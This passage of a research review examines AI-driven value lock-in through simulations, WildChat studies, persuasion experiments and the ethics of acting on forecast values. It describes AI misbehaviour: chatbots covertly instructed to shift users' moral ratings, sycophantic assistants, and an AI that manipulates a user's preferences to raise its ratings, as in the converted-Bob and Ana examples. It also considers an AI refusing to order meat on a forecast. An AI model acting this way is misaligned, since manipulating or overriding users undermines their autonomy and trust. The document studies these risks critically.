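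Both the theory and GPT-4o's forecast now imply that acceptance of same-sex relations will recover. In Ghenis's preprint, GPT-4o forecasts 66 percent acceptance in 2030, with an 80 percent range from 57 to 75. Strimling and colleagues have also published predictions through 2030. If acceptance is still near 55 percent by then, it will be hard to dismiss the fall as temporary noise in a long upward trend.

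Even a perfect forecast of moral change would not show whether the change was an improvement. Moral argument theory cannot settle this either. According to the theory, opinions spread when good-sounding reasons support them, and an argument succeeds because many people find it relevant. If most people cared about purity and only a minority cared about harm, the theory's equations would predict steady growth in support for punishing the impure.

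## Simulating how AI and people change each other's values

A forecast of survey results assumes that AI has no effect on people's answers. This assumption becomes less realistic as more people take moral advice from a few AI systems, which developers then train on what those people say. This could create a feedback loop in which AI learns beliefs from people, influences them, and learns from them again. Researchers have simulated this loop with language models trained on texts from past centuries, and with equations for how people combine evidence or adapt to a changing world. The simulations differ on whether an AI that learns more from its users makes value lock-in more or less likely, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people take from the AI.

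### PG-Coevolve

In ProgressGym's PG-Coevolve test, Qiu and colleagues start with two copies of an early century's human proxy model, one for the AI and one for the simulated people. In each century, the program then takes four steps:

1. It gives the moral questionnaire to the current century's proxy, and the algorithm under test trains the AI on the answers.
2. It trains the simulated people on the next century's answers, which stand for the moral change that history brought.
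3. It trains the simulated people on the AI's answers to the same questions.
4. It compares the simulated people's values with those of every century, and gives more credit for closeness to later ones.

The stated maximum is 45. Qiu and colleagues ran each method in only one of its two versions (iterative or independent), to save money and because some combinations suited the test poorly.

| Method | PG-Coevolve score, RLHF | PG-Coevolve score, DPO |
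|---|---|---|
| Lifelong (following) | 38.645 | 36.650 |
| Linear extrapolation | Failed | 36.538 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | Failed | **38.959** |

Training broke the AI in the failed runs, as it sometimes had with RLHF in PG-Follow and PG-Predict. Quadratic extrapolation with DPO scored highest, although it had come last among the DPO methods on both other tests. Following with RLHF scored only 0.3 points lower, so a method can do well on this test without forecasting. The best and worst scores differ by about 0.05 in cosine similarity per comparison, and with no repeated runs, that difference could be due to chance.

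The strength of the AI's influence is an assumption. The program uses the same kind of training for the AI's answers as for the next century's texts, which makes the AI roughly as influential as everything else that happened in a hundred years. The AI's answers are also the last influence before scoring.

Qiu and colleagues don't report a run without any AI, which would show whether these methods sped up moral change or slowed it down. The answer isn't obvious, as a simple model can illustrate. In the model, values are a point on a line that history moves forward by one unit per century. The AI always holds the current century's values, and in step 3 people move halfway toward them. The table shows how many centuries people are behind the record in the long run, depending on how far they move toward the next century's values in step 2.

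| Movement toward the next century's values | Without AI | With an AI that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the way | 0.25 centuries behind | 0.67 centuries behind |
| 20% of the way | 4 centuries behind | 1.5 centuries behind |

The same AI slows down people who learn quickly from history and speeds up people who learn slowly. We can't tell whether a score of 38 means the AI helped unless we know which kind of people the proxies resemble.

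The AI can help slow learners only because the simulated people don't influence it in the printed procedure. In step 1, the AI learns from the recorded century's proxy, not from the people it has already influenced. However much it changes them, both the AI and the people get fresh answers from an unaffected history in the next round, so feedback can't cause lock-in under these rules. The main text of the paper describes influence in both directions, so the released code may differ from the printed steps. If it doesn't, a small change would complete the feedback loop by having the AI learn from the simulated people instead of the recorded proxy.

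### Mistaking an echo for evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, models a feedback loop in which people and an AI influence each other's beliefs. A group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them takes a new measurement with some random error and averages it with their earlier ones. People also tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports with its own estimate and sends everyone the result.

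In this model, people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs as if it had not influenced them. Both make the same mistake as someone who becomes more certain of a rumour after hearing it back from a friend they told.

Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of a belief's variance. Ten measurements give ten times the precision of one. Let N be the number of agents, counting the AI, so that there are N − 1 people. Let *a* be the AI's trust in each person and *b* each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth. Then at each step

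AI's new confidence = its own evidence + (N − 1) · a · (a person's confidence)
person's new confidence = own evidence + b · (AI's confidence)

Substituting the first line into the second shows what happens over two steps, as a belief travels from people to the AI and back:

person's confidence two steps later = measured evidence + (N − 1) · a · b · (person's confidence now)

The outcome depends on R = (N − 1)ab. If R is below 1, the echoes of a belief fade while real measurements keep arriving. If R is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last, and confidence grows exponentially. The evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so eventually no measurement can shift anyone's belief, and people stay wherever the random errors of the early measurements put them.

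With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in both directions, R is at the threshold: 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Raising both trust levels to 0.11 increases R to 1.21, which is enough for lock-in. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values around the threshold.

| R | Strength of a belief's echo after 100 steps, compared with the original | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | The group approaches the true value |
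| 1.0 | 1 | The group still tends toward the true value, but becomes overconfident |
| 1.1 | 117 | In every run, the group becomes certain of a wrong value |

(The printed theorem concerns people's private averages, which always approach the truth. The proof concerns the beliefs they form after listening to the AI, which is clearly what the researchers meant.)

"Wrong" in this model means anything other than the exact truth, and the error may be small. If 100 people each take one measurement, the average has a typical error a tenth as large as one person's. A group that locks in early could therefore be very close to the right answer.

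The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, so they mostly cancel out. But the moral errors that worry Qiu and colleagues are shared. If nearly everyone in a slaveholding society has learned to see slavery as natural, averaging their views won't remove the error. The group will settle on it even if R is below 1 or there is no AI. The model explains how people could stop responding to good evidence, but not where good evidence about a moral question would come from.

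### How easily could R exceed 1?

The threshold looks easy to cross, because a popular chatbot has far more than 100 users. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* cautions in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and that a poll of five million people may affect someone less than a talk with five friends.

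A developer's training method might do the same. If the AI counts the average opinion of all its users as a single opinion, *a* is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and R equals *b*. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The way the AI counts users' opinions therefore matters more than the number of users.

Competition between AI systems might help, depending on who uses them. If ten AIs each serve ten of the 100 people, and trust stays at 0.1 in both directions, R is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for each group. If all 100 people consult all ten AIs and divide the same total trust among them, R is still 1, because every AI repeats the views of the same people. Personal assistants are the extreme case of separate groups, with one person and one AI in each. R is then *ab*, so lock-in requires at least one of the two to trust the other more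 than itself.

The basic model keeps trust fixed. An appendix extends the result to trust that varies between people and over time, as long as it changes slowly and total trust stays above the threshold. This covers people whose trust rises and falls a little, but not people who discover that the AI is wrong and stop listening. People in the model could discover this, because their private averages keep getting closer to the truth, even though they end up giving those averages almost no weight. A person who compared their average with the AI's answer would eventually see that the AI was wrong by far more than its stated confidence allowed. The researchers mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are.

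### One hundred language models and an authority

The same researchers also simulated the loop with written opinions, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person held a short opinion on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against them. In each of 200 rounds, the authority saw opinions from the group and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. In the prompt, the researchers told the simulated people that the authority had expertise in the topic and specified how much they trusted it.

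The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other.

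Opinions became less diverse on all four topics and ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the group started divided, with an average near 0.5, and finished close together at about 0.9. The same move to an extreme occurred in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions probably produced much of this result. The authority had to choose one existing opinion that best represented its own, so it could not report that the group disagreed. The simulated people had to state their updated opinion in fewer than ten words, could not call the issue complex, and had to take an "unambiguous stance". These instructions make it hard for the population to stay near the middle. The simulated people also never receive news, evidence or personal experience that might revive an opinion after the last person holding it has given it up.

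The simulated people also change their minds much more easily than most people on Reddit do. In one printed exchange, a simulated person first believes that Ginsburg lost her legacy because of her pride. After a single consultation, and with only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, this person concludes that Ginsburg's resilience justified staying on the court.

Another printed exchange seems to contain a software error. The authority described Ginsburg's decision as a complex balance of duty and resilience, but left out a quotation mark that the program needed to read the answer. In the next step, the program presented the simulated person's own opinion, that Ginsburg's choice was selfish, as the authority's view. The person took this as confirmation and adopted a harsher opinion. This accidentally illustrates the echo in the Bayesian model. The paper doesn't report how often it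 happened.

One check would be to run the same simulation with an authority that never sees the group's opinions. If diversity fell just as fast, the cause would be deference to a single source, not feedback. The researchers suggest giving the simulated people new evidence as well as the authority's view, to see which they follow. They also looked for signs of the feedback loop in real users' chats, which avoids the artificial prompts but makes cause and effect harder to separate.

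### An assistant that remembers who its user was

The July 2026 model from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind points to a different danger, which is delay. In it, a personal assistant learns its user's values and pulls the user back toward what it has learned. The model doesn't include confidence, so nobody in it becomes overconfident.

Without random exploration and the influence of neighbours, the equation for a person's values V shortens to the first line below. The second line shows how the assistant updates M, its estimate of those values:

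V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M − V) + w₂(E − V)
M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V − M)

As before, E is the set of values that best fits current conditions, α is the weight of the assistant, and w₂ is the weight of experience. The new number, λ, sets how fast the assistant learns about the person.

Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed v. After a while the person and the assistant also move at speed v, each some distance behind. For the assistant to move at v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails the person by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back with a force of αv/λ. To keep moving at speed v in spite of this, the person needs a stronger pull from experience, which comes only from being further behind. The lag behind current conditions is

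lag = E − V = (v / w₂) · (1 + α/λ)

The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.05. Without an assistant, the lag is 1/0.05 = 20 times the speed of change, and adding one doubles it to 40 times. If the assistant learns five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag falls to 24 times.

Neighbours don't alter this result. If everyone faces the same conditions, social influence brings people closer together but leaves the population's average lag unchanged.

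The benefit of faster learning looks like the opposite of the Bayesian result, where giving users' beliefs more weight can push a group over the threshold. The results differ because the AI in the Bayesian model passes on confidence, which builds up with each trip around the loop, while the AI in the DeepMind model passes on an old picture of the user, which does less harm the more recent it is. Learning speed and the weight given to users are also not quite the same setting, so a developer worried about both dangers might have an AI update its beliefs often but give each user little weight.

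### Recovery from sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with 60 values each and exposed them to shocks (sudden jumps in E). They measured how long people took to regain 90 percent of their earlier well-being, defined in this model as how well their values fit their conditions. The stronger the assistant's influence, the longer recovery took. Recovery was much slower when influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

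The equations give a rough estimate of these delays. The last column shows how long the remaining gap takes to halve after the first few steps of recovery.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag under steady change, as a multiple of v | Steps for the remaining gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 89 |

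In a shorter simulation of 150 steps, an extreme shock arrived at step 30. People with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Those with strongly influential assistants (α = 0.5) kept using AI heavily throughout, and Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped in persistent poor fit.

"Trapped" is probably too strong, because the basic model shows slow adaptation rather than lock-in. An appendix to the same paper proves that the effect of any shock eventually disappears in this model, whatever the settings. With the default learning rates, the equations imply that about 37 percent of the gap would remain at the end of the short simulation under strong influence, compared with about 6 percent under weak influence. A longer run would have shown both groups recovering.

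### What sycophancy changes

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. In the DeepMind model, people use their assistant less when it seems out of step with their values, and sycophancy hides the mismatch. The probability that a person uses the assistant is

P = exp(−γ(1 − s) · (distance between V and M)²)

where γ is the person's sensitivity to a mismatch, with a default of 5, and s is the degree of sycophancy. If the distance is 0.5, a person uses an honest assistant 29 percent of the time and one with a sycophancy of 0.8 about 78 percent of the time.

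In these equations, sycophancy does not slow the person's moral adaptation. The pull on a person's values is α whether they use the assistant constantly or hardly ever, so P has no effect on the lag. Sycophancy does make people worse off, because they hand over more tasks to an assistant that acts on outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues mention a more general version in which influence depends on use, but leave it out for simplicity. In that version, sycophancy would also increase the lag, which seems closer to what people fear about flattering chatbots.

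### Routes to a permanent gap

Some extensions of the model come closer to real lock-in. People may learn about the world mainly through their assistant, so what looks like experience is partly the assistant's old picture of their values. If half of what they learn comes from that picture, the lag at the default settings rises from 40 times the speed of change to 90. As the share approaches 100 percent, the lag grows without limit, because less and less from outside the loop reaches the person.

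Another extension adds values chosen by the developer. Companies train most chatbots to follow fixed principles, so they don't just copy each user. If the developer's principles pull on the assistant as strongly as the user's values do, then at the default settings the assistant pulls the user toward those principles with a force of 0.05, the same as the force of experience. The user ends up halfway between the developer's values and the ones that fit current conditions. Unlike the delays in the basic model, this gap remains even if conditions never change again, and every user of the same system would feel the same pull.

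Assistants may also learn from each other, for example by training on text that other AI systems wrote. If they learn from each other faster than from their users, they become more like each other than like those users. Rival AI systems would then offer less protection than the same number of independent ones.

Conditions may depend on people's values, because laws and institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions move toward average opinion at the same rate as people learn from experience, society without AI changes half as fast as outside forces alone would change it. With the assistant at its default settings, that fraction falls to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

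### Whether to adapt at all

In the basic model, any fixed amount of influence from an assistant makes people's values lag further behind steady change. Tomašev and colleagues prove this as a theorem, but it follows almost directly from how they define the assistant. M is a running average of the person's past values, so it is never ahead of them, and being pulled toward it can only slow them down. A real assistant could also describe how conditions have changed, present an argument the person hasn't heard, or explain how other societies live. If it helped people learn about current conditions as much as their own experience does, w₂ would double from 0.05 to 0.1, and the lag would drop from 40 times the speed of change back to 20. The theorem is a good reason not to build assistants that only reflect their users, but it doesn't apply to assistants that also inform them.

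Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when a person's values fit current conditions badly. If it only reduced its influence, it would keep its old picture of the person and pull them back toward it once its influence returned. But the assistant would have to know which values fit current conditions best. This information is available in the simulation, whereas a real assistant would need an indirect sign, such as whether the person seems to be doing well.

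Even with perfect information about E, helping people adapt might be the wrong goal. For Virginia's planters, E moved toward accepting slavery, and an assistant that kept reminding a planter of older scruples would have scored badly for delaying the change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a strong attachment to past values could protect people when society is abandoning human rights.

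## Looking for lock-in among real users

Simulations can show how value lock-in might happen, but only data about people can show whether it is happening. To establish it, researchers would need evidence of five things:

1. Using AI changes people's values.
2. The changes last.
3. Many people change in the same direction.
4. Later AI models learn the changed values from people.
5. Those values become harder to correct than they were before.

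Some of these could be true without the others. A chatbot might make a million people's views on lying stricter for only a week, or permanently make half of them stricter and half more lenient, and neither would be lock-in.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The most direct search for lock-in among real users is the last part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which looked for signs that people's ideas were becoming more alike. It used *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded. The collection had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The study removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, because each opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others.

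A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". The researchers arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Another model picked out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and most of the analysis used only these.

The main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that holds both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B the number on that branch,

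diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the two concepts in every pair share only the trunk, B equals T and diversity is 1. If every pair fits on a branch of 1,000 concepts, T/B is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5.

This formula gives enormous weight to repetition. If one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice, T/B for that pair is a million. The average is then about 1,000 and diversity is again 0.5, even if all the other pairs are unrelated. A single concept that makes up 3 percent of all mentions has this effect. A few very active users with one favourite subject, or some automated messages that escaped the filter, could make it look as if the whole population were converging.

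The measure also counts the subjects people discuss, not their opinions on them. Messages for and against abortion both contain the concept "abortion", so measured diversity could stay the same even if everyone came to agree on the issue.

### Before and after each new version

Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but concede that this doesn't explain the large gap on value-laden subjects.

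They then looked at three dates when WildChat switched to a newer model version: GPT-3.5's June 2023 version and the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their method, a regression kink design, fits one curve to diversity before the switch and another after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences change smoothly, so an abrupt change is a hint that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three dates.

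The researchers repeated the test with other filters and measures. The June 2023 result was significant on all six, but the January 2024 result for GPT-3.5 was significant on only two. They also followed a few hundred of the heaviest users to see whether the same person's diversity dropped after each update. The table gives the size of that drop in standard deviations of the variation that the regression left unexplained, calculated from the published coefficients.

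| Measure of diversity | Slope after GPT-3.5's January 2024 update | Change per update in the same user | p-value of that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts (main measure) | Down, significant | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lineage, all concepts | Down, significant | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Lineage, all concepts, automated messages removed | Down, p = 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden concepts | Down, p = 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
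| Spread across topics, value-laden concepts | Up, p = 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden concepts | Down, p = 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

All six estimates for individual users are negative, which mildly supports the hypothesis, but the measures overlap so much that they would tend to agree anyway. The effects are small, and only two are significant at the 5 percent level. The user regression also tests for a drop in level, while the kink design tests for a change in slope.

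Among light users, however, diversity tended to rise with use. The researchers think this is partly because people who got less out of ChatGPT stopped using it, and partly because newcomers kept finding new uses for it.

### Other reasons for the drops

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from their first conversations in 2024. Use of the service as a whole changed a good deal over six months, but individual users mostly kept their habits. The overall trends came from new users who behaved differently from the start.

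Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat and found its users very unusual, with experts overrepresented and a lot of automated use. This undercuts the claim in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the data are free of self-selection. People's uses of WildChat were also changing quickly. Requests to generate text rose from 23 to 55 percent of conversations between March 2023 and August 2024, while simple factual questions fell by half. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a further shift toward conversational and personal topics.

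Comparing heavy users with themselves over time controls for the arrival of newcomers, as far as internet addresses can identify a person. It doesn't account for changes in what those users were doing, because the regression controls for language and conversation length but not type of task. A gradual change in tasks would produce a sudden bend only if it happened to speed up near an update. A useful check would be to run the same test on dozens of dates with no update. If bends turned up often, the three in the study would be little evidence that the updates had an effect.

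A new version of a model can also change what people type without changing what they think. Users' follow-up messages respond to the model's answers, so if a new version brings up fewer subjects, its users probably will too, from the first day. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users experimented more with their wording after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a reaction in the opposite direction. The lock-in researchers write of their own result, "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

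WildChat therefore offers weak evidence that users' subjects narrowed after updates, and almost none about their values.

### Whether conversations change moral views

Experiments can test this directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues surveyed people only right after they had written with the opinionated model. Later experiments have checked whether such changes in views last.

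Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. Participants spent five minutes discussing each of four misdeeds with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted instead about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight misdeeds again about two weeks later.

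| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing and likeable, which suggests they didn't notice the persuasion. The chatbot had no consistent lasting effect on how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved.

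The design makes the size of these shifts hard to judge. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even without a chatbot. The comparison condition averaged high and low ratings together, so movements toward the middle would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses exclude this explanation, but randomly assigning the direction the chatbot argued for would have been more convincing. They also chose misdeeds that people consider moderately wrong, because these leave room for change in both directions. A five-minute conversation with a chatbot would probably have less effect on more firmly held views, such as those about slavery.

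A much larger trial came close to testing whether values change under more ordinary conditions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. The questionnaire covered moral foundations, personal values and political position, but participants answered those questions only once, before the trial, so the trial can't show whether their values changed.

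Personalisation made no significant difference to most of what the trial measured, including how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they thought they had disclosed, whether they regretted disclosing it, and how many physically impossible suggestions they accepted in a final test. People with personalised chatbots were at first less willing to follow the advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but willingness and closeness both rose in every group over the five days.

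Participants also became more accepting of people who seek advice, care or friendship from AI, or share intimate information with it. The increase was largest for sharing intimate information. This is a change in social norms, if not in deep moral values. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The growing willingness to follow advice is relevant to lock-in because trust in AI drives the feedback loop in the Bayesian model.

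Studies of real conversations have found few clear cases of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched chatbot transcripts for signs that users had formed distorted beliefs about reality, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations. It found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. But a transcript can show such a change only if the user gives some sign of it, and a slow shift over months would be easy to miss.

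### Whether people become more alike

People who write with AI often produce similar text. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more similar because the model suggested much the same things to everyone. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, warns that perspectives may narrow along with language. Similar essays are only indirect evidence of narrower perspectives, since a student can hand in an AI's argument without believing it.

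Zhu and colleagues studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their requests, leaving aside the topics. Regular users settled on two to four ways of asking within about five sessions, though they kept bringing new kinds of tasks. The ways of asking varied from user to user, and the average distance between users didn't shrink.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users tried 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of tasks and subjects over time, while light and moderate WildChat users tried more.

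AI can also expose people to views they would rarely meet. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican about environmental policy. The researchers measured their warmth toward Republicans again a week later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots took unexpected positions, either as political opponents who agreed with participants or as allies who disagreed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued for or against their own party's side with an AI's help, and the effect on their attitudes depended on the design of the dialogue. Teng and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

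These results count against the idea that AI always entrenches what people already think. They also make a loss of diversity harder to treat as a warning sign, because a diversity score could fall for good reasons. For example, Democrats and Republicans might come to dislike each other less, or many people might each give up a different conspiracy theory.

### Whether models learn the change, and whether it can be undone

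Chatbots and users can influence each other within a conversation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the human mainly drove the delusion. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones. But this feedback occurs through the text of the conversation, so it can affect one user without changing the language model that everyone else uses.

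Lock-in across a society would require users' changed values to get into the next model. This could happen because developers do train models on recorded chats, and Hicke and Tomlinson mention that researchers have already used WildChat for this. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* assumes that new GPT versions had learned from recent users, but it doesn't compare the versions' values with those users' values. A company could test the assumption by training two versions of its next model, one with and one without the conversations recorded since the last release, and giving both the same moral questionnaire.

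There is almost as little evidence on correction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that students adjusted their reliance on an assistant when they received feedback after each conversation. Without feedback, students found assistants highly persuasive regardless of the assistants' accuracy, and didn't become more careful with repeated use. This is worrying for moral questions, which seldom have answers that users can check. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that flattering models make users more confident, which could make them harder to persuade later.

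Neither finding shows that values people pick up from AI are harder to correct than other values. To test that, researchers could change people's views on an issue through either a chatbot or an essay with the same arguments, then give everyone good reasons to change back and compare how many in each group do.

The evidence is therefore much better for the early steps towards lock-in than for the later ones. AI can shift moral judgments, and in one small experiment the shifts lasted two weeks. It is unclear whether ordinary use moves many people in the same direction, since there are some signs of narrowing and some of broadening. None of these studies shows later models absorbing the shifted values or the values becoming harder to correct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* recommends randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users and outsiders could run with a browser extension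 that alters a chatbot's answers.

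## Deciding whether an AI should act on predicted values

Even an excellent forecast of moral change does not settle what an AI should do about it. Suppose forecasters with a very good record predict that in fifty years 75 percent of people in some country will think it wrong to eat meat, up from 10 percent today. Millions of people in the country already use an AI to find recipes, order groceries and plan school lunches. Anyone who builds an AI to anticipate moral progress will eventually have to decide whether it should act on a forecast like this one.

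### Four policies for one forecast

The developers could have the AI follow current values. It would give anyone who asked a recipe for beef stew and put chicken on a school menu. If someone asked whether eating meat was wrong, it would explain that most people find it acceptable and outline the arguments.

They could instead have the AI act on the predicted values, gently or forcefully. It might list a bean stew above the beef stew, or leave meat off menus unless someone requested it. It might argue against meat with people who had only asked about oven temperatures. At the extreme, it would refuse to order meat.

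Another policy is to help people reason. The AI would tell anyone who wanted to think about the matter how farmers raise pigs, what researchers know about pain in fish, and what a hill farmer would lose if people stopped eating lamb. Then it would leave the decision to them.

Keeping the AI easy to revise guides developers more than it guides the AI's answers, so they can combine it with any of the other policies. They would publish the AI's rule about meat, invite objections, set a date to reconsider the rule, and make sure they could still change it.

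A forecast of future values is useful even if the AI never acts on it. A government planning a slaughterhouse meant to last fifty years would want to see it, as would a philosopher deciding which current practices to examine for moral error.

### The case for acting early

Suppose the country slaughters a billion animals a year, and the number will fall to 250 million as opinion changes. If the AI made the whole decline happen ten years earlier, it would spare 7.5 billion animals, which is ten years times the eventual drop of 750 million a year.

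These animals have no say in current values, just as enslaved people had none in the values of eighteenth-century Virginia. Anyone who defends having an AI follow current values has to accept that such an AI would have helped run the plantations there until the planters changed their minds.

But this argument depends mostly on a moral claim about animals, and the forecast adds little. The 7.5 billion deaths matter because of that claim, which, if right, is right already. The forecast helps only as evidence for the claim, and its strength depends on why opinion will change. If people will reject meat after learning more about what pigs feel, their later opinion deserves some weight. If they will reject it because factories can grow cheap steak in tanks, the predicted change may mostly reflect the price of steak, although people who lose nothing by rejecting meat may also judge more fairly.

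Accurately predicted values can also be terrible. In 1600, a perfect forecast of the values of 1750 might have led an AI to defend racial slavery.

### Mandates, self-fulfilling forecasts and power

Most people now alive in the imagined country have not agreed to live by the values of 2076. A parliament may also ban something before most voters want it to, but voters can remove the parliament, a power users do not have over an AI. The people of 2076 have not authorised an AI to act on their values either, and they might object to anyone imposing their opinions on earlier generations.

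Philosophers have studied a version of this problem within a single life. Tomašev and colleagues cite Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of what their past, present and expected future selves value. Suppose Ana eats meat now but will later reject it. Her present self rates a meat dinner at +4 and her future self rates it at −6. Leaving her past self aside, the dinner is worth serving if her future self has less than 40 percent of the weight. Predicting her future values does not determine that weight. The problem is harder for a society, because many of the "future selves" are other people.

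A forecast that an AI acts on can also make itself come true. Let N be the share of people who would come to reject meat without the AI, F the forecast, and k the AI's influence, from 0 to 1. A simple model of the result is

actual share = N + k(F − N)

If N is 40 percent and k is 0.8, a forecast of 75 percent produces an outcome of 68 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent produces an outcome of 16 percent. Either forecaster would look nearly right if the AI acted on their prediction, so a good record would no longer be evidence of forecasting skill. Researchers could compare users with people who had never used the AI, as long as enough such people remained.

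Whoever chooses the forecast would have a good deal of power, because reasonable methods can produce very different forecasts, as they did for American opinion on same-sex relations, and someone also has to choose the population, the date and the moral questions. A company that sold plant-based burgers could sponsor the forecast about eating meat, and a government could choose the one about obedience to the state. Qiu and colleagues adopted neutrality as a safeguard and promised to help expose anyone who abuses their data, but neither measure limits who can choose the forecast.

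### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Alignment methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when preferences change and the AI can influence the change. In the paper's model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines the reward R that the person assigns to each of the AI's actions. Those actions affect both the outside situation and the next θ. Anyone adding up the rewards must therefore choose which state of mind to use when evaluating each step.

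In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one it shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

The same can happen with Ana's dinners. Suppose she gets 6 points of satisfaction a day from the AI's meals, and would get 8 if she came to reject meat. Persuading her would annoy her, a one-time loss of 40 points. An AI that maximised her satisfaction over a week would leave her alone. Over a year it would persuade her, because the extra 2 points a day would make up for the loss after 20 days. If vegetarians were harder to please, the same AI would have an incentive to soothe any doubts she had about meat. In each case, the AI would act without considering whether eating meat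 is wrong.

A shorter planning period removes some but not all of these incentives. Clickbait, for example, works immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted AI is more likely to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count. The table applies them to Ana.

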